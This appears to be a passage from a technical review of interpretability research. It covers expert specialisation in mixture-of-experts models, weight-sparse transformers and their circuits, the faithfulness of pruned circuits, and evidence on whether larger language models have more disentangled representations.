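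This happens because a head's contribution is roughly the product of four trained numbers when all of them are small. The gradient for each number is proportional to the product of the other three, so larger contributions grow faster. Suppose all four numbers start at 0.02 in one head and 0.01 in another. By the time the first head's numbers are large, the second head's have only reached about 0.012. The first head then supplies the whole weight, which removes the error that drives the growth, so the second head stops growing.

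If the head that holds w₀ holds neither w₁ nor w₂, removing it lowers the error on task A from 1 to 0 and raises the error on task B from 1 to 4. Each weight ends up in a random head, independently of the others, so the chance that neither w₁ nor w₂ shares a head with w₀ is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

The proof shows that gradient descent can make features local even when locality does not lower the training loss. But the model in the proof receives its three features already separated, and its design prevents the heads from mixing them. A language model has to learn its own features, and its heads can mix them. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that this mechanism explains the gains in SmolLM3 and the other models.

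### What experts specialise in

Mixture-of-experts models have modules by design, called experts. A small part of the network, the router, chooses a few experts for each token. Designers choose the number of experts, but training determines what each one does. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes a dispute between researchers who think experts specialise in subjects such as biology and those who think they mostly handle surface features of text. Its analysis supports a narrower kind of specialisation, in which experts perform specific operations that often occur in only one subject. For example, one expert in OLMoE responds to legal and patent citations.

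How much experts specialise varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly routers favoured each expert for Hebrew and for English. Routers favoured 56.2% of experts for one language over the other in a Qwen model, and about a quarter in a Nemotron model. The threshold was a relative difference of only 0.1, so an expert classed as Hebrew may still process a lot of English.

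Experts also contain smaller specialised parts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looked at neurons selected for exactly one subject and measured whether they gathered in particular experts:

enrichment = subject's share of these neurons in one expert / subject's share of these neurons overall

If legal text accounts for 20% of such neurons overall but 50% of those in one expert, that expert's enrichment for legal text is 2.5. Every subject had enriched experts in every layer studied, but an expert could contain neurons for several subjects. A whole expert can therefore be too coarse a unit for circuit analysis, just as a whole MLP block can.

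*Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) introduces a way to find specialised experts in models that process both images and text, using only the router's weights. But these weights, like neuron activity, do not show whether a task needs a given expert. The results also do not apply directly to dense models, which have no router.

### Transformers with almost no connections

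Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI restricted the wiring much more severely in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread one concept over many coordinates of the residual stream.

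They tested the models on 20 tasks that each had two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to keep as few nodes as possible while the model still did the task well. A node was a small unit, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head, and an edge was a single nonzero weight. They fixed every deleted node at its average activation. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

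The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In Python, a string must close with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, so the model has to find the opening mark and copy its type. In the first MLP block, one neuron is active for either type of opening mark, so its activation shows where the string began. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

A later attention head uses the first of these signals to decide where to attend. Suppose the opening mark gets an attention score of 6 and twenty other tokens get 0. Attention converts scores into shares with exponentials, so the opening mark's share is:

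e⁶ / (e⁶ + 20) ≈ 0.95

The head then copies the second signal from the opening mark to the end of the text. A positive value raises the score for a closing double mark, and a negative value raises the score for a single one.

The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could have found the circuit by following the connections, without knowing the task in advance. They were less hopeful about a circuit that determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Its six main channels have 283 connections, and the parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their description have another 1,217.

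The bracket circuit allows a stricter test because its algorithm has a flaw. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and closes with two brackets if the average is high enough. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.025 over 80. If the full model uses this algorithm, it should fail on long nested lists, and it did. As predicted, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made it close a simple list with two brackets. These predictions are better evidence than the circuit's score on its own task because they were tested on the whole model, with inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

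Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuits were sufficient, since the model could still do a task when the researchers fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value, and necessary, since the model did much worse when they removed only the circuit. Neither test measures whether a circuit is specific to its task. On harder tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several nodes that also did other work, though less so than in dense models.

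Most of a sparse model remains unexplained, as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) tested individual weights on the full range of training text. It used a language model to write a short explanation of when each weight matters, then checked the explanation on new text. The explanations passed for 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense ones, so sparse training helps a good deal but still leaves most weights without a short explanation that passes.

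The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, partly because AI chips process solid blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights improved both. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they expect that models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones.

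### Circuits that pruning creates

A mask trained to preserve performance on a task might select nodes that together do the task in a way the full model does not. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and found clear cases of this. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than dense ones on two of three tasks, with weaker results on the third. But pruning also produced a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".

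Some nodes also changed roles. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. In another circuit, an attention head focused on a name in the original model but attended equally to every word in the pruned model, which still got the right answer.

The most serious problem was that many of the pruned circuits failed on new examples. In sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both people had the same gender, the original model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong. They gave the right answers on the pruning examples without following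 the rule that the model used.

Drori mostly set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but suggests that replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did, may be more faithful. The results therefore don't directly refute the circuits for Python code, and the bracket circuit made correct predictions about the full model. But Drori's results do weaken the 16-fold comparison, which is based only on a circuit's size and task score. The masks of Csordás and colleagues carry a similar risk, as Drori cites earlier experiments in which masks got good performance on image tasks even from networks with random weights.

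### From sparse models back to dense ones

Understanding a sparse model perfectly would not show that an ordinary model works the same way, since the restriction on weights may have led the sparse model to a different solution. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models predict the same tokens poorly. The correlation between their losses was 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two dense models trained from different random starts. This is weak evidence of shared mechanisms, because some tokens are hard to predict by any method.

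They therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP block. They trained the sparse model to match the dense one's activations and to give similar outputs when the calculation switched from one model to the other partway through. They could then change a node they understood in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense one.

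Changing the node for the type of quotation mark from double to single made a dense model with four layers much more likely to output a single mark. A similar change to a node that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The dense model must therefore have directions that affect these answers roughly as expected. But the bridges match the two models only at certain points, and between those points the dense model could compute its activations quite differently.

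In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao describes the need to train new models as a drawback of the approach. Bridges would not remove this drawback, because a sparse model that imitated everything a leading dense model does would be too expensive to train. Gao and colleagues suggest instead training a sparse model on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests.

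## Whether stronger models are more disentangled

Special training methods would matter less if ordinary networks became easier to analyse as they grew stronger. In *Transparency and AGI safety* (2021), jylin04 conjectured that stronger AI systems might develop more disentangled representations, which would make circuit analysis easier. jylin04 reasoned that the world, on the scales people care about, is well described by discrete things that combine into larger ones, and that minds that model such a world efficiently probably have an edge in achieving their goals. Researchers would still have to ask whether each deployed model is modular enough, jylin04 added.

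### From a composable world to a separable network

The first premise is plausible for much of what language models deal with. Sentences consist of words, and an expression such as 6 + 2 × 5 contains smaller expressions. But drawing a conclusion about the inside of a network from this premise takes several more steps.

One of them is that an efficient model keeps separate things in separate units. But efficiency can favour mixing them, because a layer in superposition can store many more rare features than it has neurons. Such a layer models a discrete world better than a layer with one feature per neuron, even though its neurons are polysemantic. Its representation may still be disentangled along directions, so the conjecture could hold for directions even if it fails for neurons.

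Han and colleagues give a reason to expect separation anyway. Predicting the end of a detective novel can require deduction, a judgement about motives and the physics of a bullet's path, all at once. If these computations shared neurons, they would interfere with one another, and training on one would damage the others. A system that handles more kinds of problem would then be under more pressure to keep them apart. But computations interfere while the model is running only if they run together. Norwegian grammar and chess notation rarely matter to the same token, so they can share neurons with little interference at that stage, although training on one would still change weights that the other uses.

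Success on a composable task also doesn't show that a network solves it by combining the circuits it uses for the subtasks. Kisako and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B arithmetic expressions with three terms. The model calculated the result correctly 91% of the time, and it was always right when asked which part to calculate first. A person would need to know which part comes first to calculate the result. Yet the circuit for finding the first part recovered only 0.24 of the performance on calculation, the same as the circuit for verb agreement. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the model may compute several terms at once or rely on many heuristics. The model may also work out the order differently when it calculates than when it is asked about the order in words.

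jylin04 hoped that if a stronger future network could add with perfect accuracy, analysts might study how it represents addition and use that as a starting point for understanding everything else. A high score on arithmetic does not provide that starting point if the network achieves it with a collection of heuristics.

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried to extract single skills from general networks. They found that a skill was often not confined to a set of parts that pruning could isolate, so they experimented with an extra training penalty that aligns the wanted skill with removable parts. Their result is evidence against assuming that a network develops a distinct part when it learns a distinct skill, although the study was not designed to compare weak networks with strong ones.

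Even if a disentangled network would perform best, training might not find it. jylin04 makes a similar point elsewhere in the same post, when discussing AI timelines. Gradient descent follows a path that depends on the starting weights and the data, rather than searching all possible networks systematically, so it may never reach that network.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks evolved through an open-ended search with networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. The outputs matched, but the evolved networks kept different aspects of the picture largely separate, while the trained ones had what Kumar and colleagues call a "fractured entangled representation". Each network draws only one picture, so the experiment is weak evidence about language models, but it does rule out the claim that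 equally good networks must be equally disentangled.

### Olah's curve

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post, describes a less steady relation between model strength and interpretability. Its author wrote it after long exchanges with Olah but warned that it was an interpretation of Olah's views.

In this picture, very simple models are easy to understand. Linear regression, for example, has one coefficient per input. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer. Olah expected this to continue until roughly human-level performance, after which models might move to concepts that are still crisp but alien to people.

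Beyond that point, representations could stay disentangled while becoming harder and harder for people to understand. The last step of jylin04's argument, from disentangled representations to easier analysis, would then fail for the strongest systems. The post's author thought the final decline might only reflect the limits of human analysts, and that someone with AI assistance might avoid it.

Olah's example of the rising part of the curve was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older image classifier. InceptionV1 is more accurate but has about a twelfth as many parameters, so the example links interpretability to capability or design, not size.

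In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether the rise continued after InceptionV1. They showed people images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. They collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models. Neither larger models nor larger datasets made the units easier to predict. No newer model was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the latest ones seemed harder. This is good evidence against a steady rise for single units in image models, but it leaves open whether features became clearer along directions that combine many units.

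### What the language-model comparisons vary

A "stronger" language model may be larger, trained for longer, better at the tasks under study, or more capable in general. These properties usually go together, and a comparison that changes several at once cannot show which one affects disentanglement.

| Comparison | Size (parameters) | Training | Success on the tested tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and six newer models, Han and colleagues | 0.124 billion against 24–123 billion | Different data; only the newer models are instruction-tuned | GPT-2 fails nearly all the reasoning tasks |
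| The six newer models, Han and colleagues | 24–123 billion | Four model families | High in all six |
| Three Llama and three Qwen models, Bair and colleagues | 1–8 billion and 3–14 billion | Same family | Not held equal |
| Three Qwen3 models, Kisako and colleagues | 1.7–8 billion | Same family | Rises with size on most tasks |
| Checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, Li and Subramani | 1 billion | Length varies | Near chance for most of training |
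| Base and instruction-tuned versions, Li and Subramani | 2 billion and 3 billion | Tuning added | Not held equal |

No row varies general capability while keeping the other three fixed, and none includes a leading commercial model.

### GPT-2 as the weak model

The comparison with GPT-2 looks like the best support for the conjecture. Han and colleagues ran the same search for important neurons in GPT-2 as in the six large models they used for ablations. In GPT-2, the important neurons for two tasks overlapped 2.67 times as much when the tasks came from the same domain as when they came from different domains. The effect size, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of the scores, was 0.37 in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in each large model. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's effect size fell to 0.17, so the model showed hardly any separation between kinds of reasoning.

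But GPT-2 can't do most of these tasks. It answered both prompts in a pair correctly 77% of the time for language, but only 3% for formal, 5% for physical and 9% for social reasoning. Guessing would give 25%. GPT-2 scored below that because it usually preferred the same answer for both prompts, even though their correct answers differ.

If a model never works out the answer, attribution patching still returns the top 0.1% of neurons, even though there is no mechanism to find. GPT-2 barely has the reasoning abilities being tested, so a lack of structure in its top neurons does not show that weak models entangle those abilities. Han and colleagues used GPT-2 mainly to check that their prompts alone did not create the pattern, and it is a reasonable choice for that.

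The effect sizes also have a technical problem. The top 0.1% is about 37 neurons in GPT-2 and at least 1,311 in the large models. One shared neuron therefore changes the Jaccard index by very different amounts:

GPT-2: 1 / (37 + 37 − 1) ≈ 1.4%  
smallest large set: 1 / (1,311 + 1,311 − 1) ≈ 0.04%

Such coarse steps increase the spread of GPT-2's scores, which lowers the effect size even if the underlying separation is the same. The ratios differ less, and GPT-2's 2.67 is not far below the lowest ratio among the large models, 3.5. Han and colleagues describe GPT-2's effect as "an order of magnitude weaker", but 0.37 is more than half of 0.68.

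A fairer test would use only tasks that both models can do. In this set, those are the language tasks, on which the large models averaged 83%.

### Larger models that can do the tasks

The six large models avoid this problem because they do well in all four domains. The table shows the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain neuron overlap, and the same ratio for ablation damage.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Overlap ratio | Damage ratio |
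|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 24 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 4.8 | 11.4 |
| OLMo 2 | 32 | 5.9 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| Mistral Large | 123 | 4.3 | 8.5 |

Neither ratio rises with model size. Their rank correlations with parameter count are about 0.03 and 0.06, although six models are too few to rule out a moderate trend. The two Qwen2.5 models give the cleanest comparison, and the larger one is slightly less separated on both measures.

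Task success doesn't predict separation here either. OLMo 2 passed the accuracy threshold on the fewest tasks, 35 of 46, but has the highest ratios. The larger Qwen2.5 model passed the threshold on all 46. Since each model's ratios include only the tasks it passed, OLMo 2's ratios come from a smaller and probably easier set.

Bair and colleagues do report a trend. They write that larger models "exhibit stronger localization", meaning that removing five task-specific attention heads does more damage to the task. They suggest that a model with more capacity can afford to let heads specialise. Their own results are much less regular. These are the average losses in points:

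| Task | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 22.8 | 40.8 | 40.6 | 31.7 | 60.5 | 23.3 |
| Code | 6.9 | 10.4 | 11.7 | 49.0 | 34.9 | 36.0 |
| Swearing | 73.0 | 36.0 | 80.0 | 21.8 | 61.2 | 32.6 |
| Rhyming | 32.7 | 20.1 | 18.3 | 17.4 | 27.7 | 30.1 |

The loss rises with every increase in model size only for code in Llama and rhyming in Qwen. From the smallest to the largest model in a family, it rises in five of the eight cases and falls in three. On maths, the largest of the three Qwen models loses the least.

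Some of the increases may come from differences in starting accuracy, because a model cannot lose more points than it has. Llama 8B normally scores 78.5% on GSM8K, so its loss of 40.6 points is 52% of its score. If the 1B model normally scores below about 44%, its loss of 22.8 points is proportionally at least as large.

The measured loss also depends on how thorough the search is. Tripling the number of runs raised the maths loss in Llama 8B from 40.6 to 52.4 points, because the search found more important heads. Bair and colleagues used 100 runs to find maths heads in the two larger Qwen models and 200 in the smallest. They also removed five heads from each model, whatever its size, which is 1% of the heads in Qwen 3B and 0.26% in Qwen 14B. If the same loss comes from removing a smaller share of the heads, the ability is arguably more local. But a low loss in a large model could also mean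 that the search missed heads, or that other heads compensated for the removed ones.

Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the two smaller Llama models, one or two heads mattered for all three subjects. Removing just one of them reduced accuracy to about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, on both WMDP and MMLU, a general knowledge test. Scores on other general benchmarks hardly changed. In Llama 8B, no method of choosing which heads to remove greatly reduced accuracy on WMDP.

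Bair and colleagues think the small models rely on heads for the multiple-choice format, and that heads for particular subjects may appear only in larger models. The larger model, Llama 8B, seems to depend less on one shared part, though its processing of these questions is also less localized. An analyst can find and remove a head in the small models, but the search found no equivalent in Llama 8B.

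Larger models also depended more on the universal heads, which many tasks need. Removing the universal head whose loss did the most damage lowered the average on general benchmarks by 23.8 points in Llama 1B, 32.6 in Llama 3B and 37.9 in Llama 8B. These losses have the same problem with starting accuracy as the maths losses. If the maths losses are evidence that specialised heads become more important in larger models, these are equally good evidence that universal heads do too.

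### The same family at three sizes

Kisako and colleagues measured cross-task faithfulness, the share of one task's performance that another task's circuit recovers, in three Qwen3 models. Averaging their scores over related tasks gives:

| Circuit and task | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic circuits on arithmetic | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Arithmetic circuits on language | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
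| Language circuits on arithmetic | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Arithmetic circuits on spelling out expressions | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

Arithmetic and language were about equally separate at all three model sizes, even though the models' abilities differed greatly. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose from 43% to 86% to 100% on verb agreement, and from 30% to 79% to 98% on naming a thing's category. The separation was therefore already present in the smallest model, which did these language tasks poorly.

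In the last row, separation decreases with size. In the largest model, the arithmetic circuits recover almost half of the performance on turning expressions into words or back, compared with less than a fifth in the smallest. Larger models might use more of the same connections for arithmetic and for these conversions, for example to read numbers. Or the circuits, which always contain the top 2.5% of connections, might include more connections that the task doesn't need in a larger model. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the spelling circuits of the 8-billion-parameter model include such connections, because those circuits recovered less of the performance on other tasks when each one was only as large as it needed to be.

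They also grouped each model's tasks into a tree, based on how well the circuit for one task could do the others, and compared the trees. The trees for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. Llama 3.1 8B is about as large as Qwen3-8B, but its tree was rather different, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.59 with the other models' trees. Kisako and colleagues found no simple relation between how similar the trees were and either model family or parameter count.

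### Longer training at a fixed size

Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They measured circuit reuse, which is how much the same parts of the model recur across examples. Reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens, less than 1% of the roughly 4 trillion the model trained on, and declined for the rest of pretraining.

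The decline is evidence against the idea that longer training makes a task's circuit more stable, but it is weaker evidence about disentanglement. An untrained or barely trained model may process every example in much the same crude way, which gives high reuse. If it later develops a separate feature for each name, reuse will fall even though the representation has become more disentangled. The model's accuracy was also around chance for most of pretraining, so many of these circuits have the same weakness as GPT-2's.

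Li and Subramani's results also allow a comparison that favours the conjecture. They tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B both before and after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Size and pretraining are the same within each pair. The table gives the specificity gap for neuron circuits, which is how much more a task suffers from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's:

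| Model and scoring method | Zero ablation, before → after | Mean ablation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG | 26.0 → 31.4 | 34.2 → 35.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RelP | 17.9 → 34.0 | 29.3 → 33.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, EAP-IG | 19.9 → 26.4 | 32.2 → 34.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RelP | 17.5 → 27.9 | 26.4 → 27.7 |

The gap rises in all eight comparisons, but the increases shrink to between 1.3 and 4.6 points with mean ablation, so much of the change under zero ablation may reflect how the tuned models react to unnatural activations. A tuned model that starts with a higher score can also lose more accuracy points, which could widen the gap. Instruction tuning is also a special kind of extra training that may affect how a model answers test questions more than how it represents the world.

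### Wider layers and interference

Size could also affect how features share a layer. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore controlled the amount of superposition in a toy model like that of Elhage and colleagues by adjusting a penalty on large weights. When superposition was strong, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, for many distributions of feature frequency. They found that open language models are also in strong superposition and follow the same rule.

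The rule has a simple geometric basis. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d. Suppose 50 other features are active, each with a strength of 1. The typical interference with a feature is then:

1,000 dimensions: √(50 / 1,000) ≈ 0.22  
10,000 dimensions: √(50 / 10,000) ≈ 0.07

The wider layer has less interference between features, but it may pack them at least as tightly. If the layer becomes ten times as wide and the number of stored features grows from 5,000 to 80,000, the number of features per dimension rises from five to eight. A larger model could therefore be more disentangled than a small one along the right directions, yet harder to analyze neuron by neuron because more of its neurons are polysemantic.

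Removing a neuron for French text did far less damage in the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters than in the one with 70 million, which would fit this account. The larger model may spread the feature over many shared neurons, or it may have more neurons dedicated to French.
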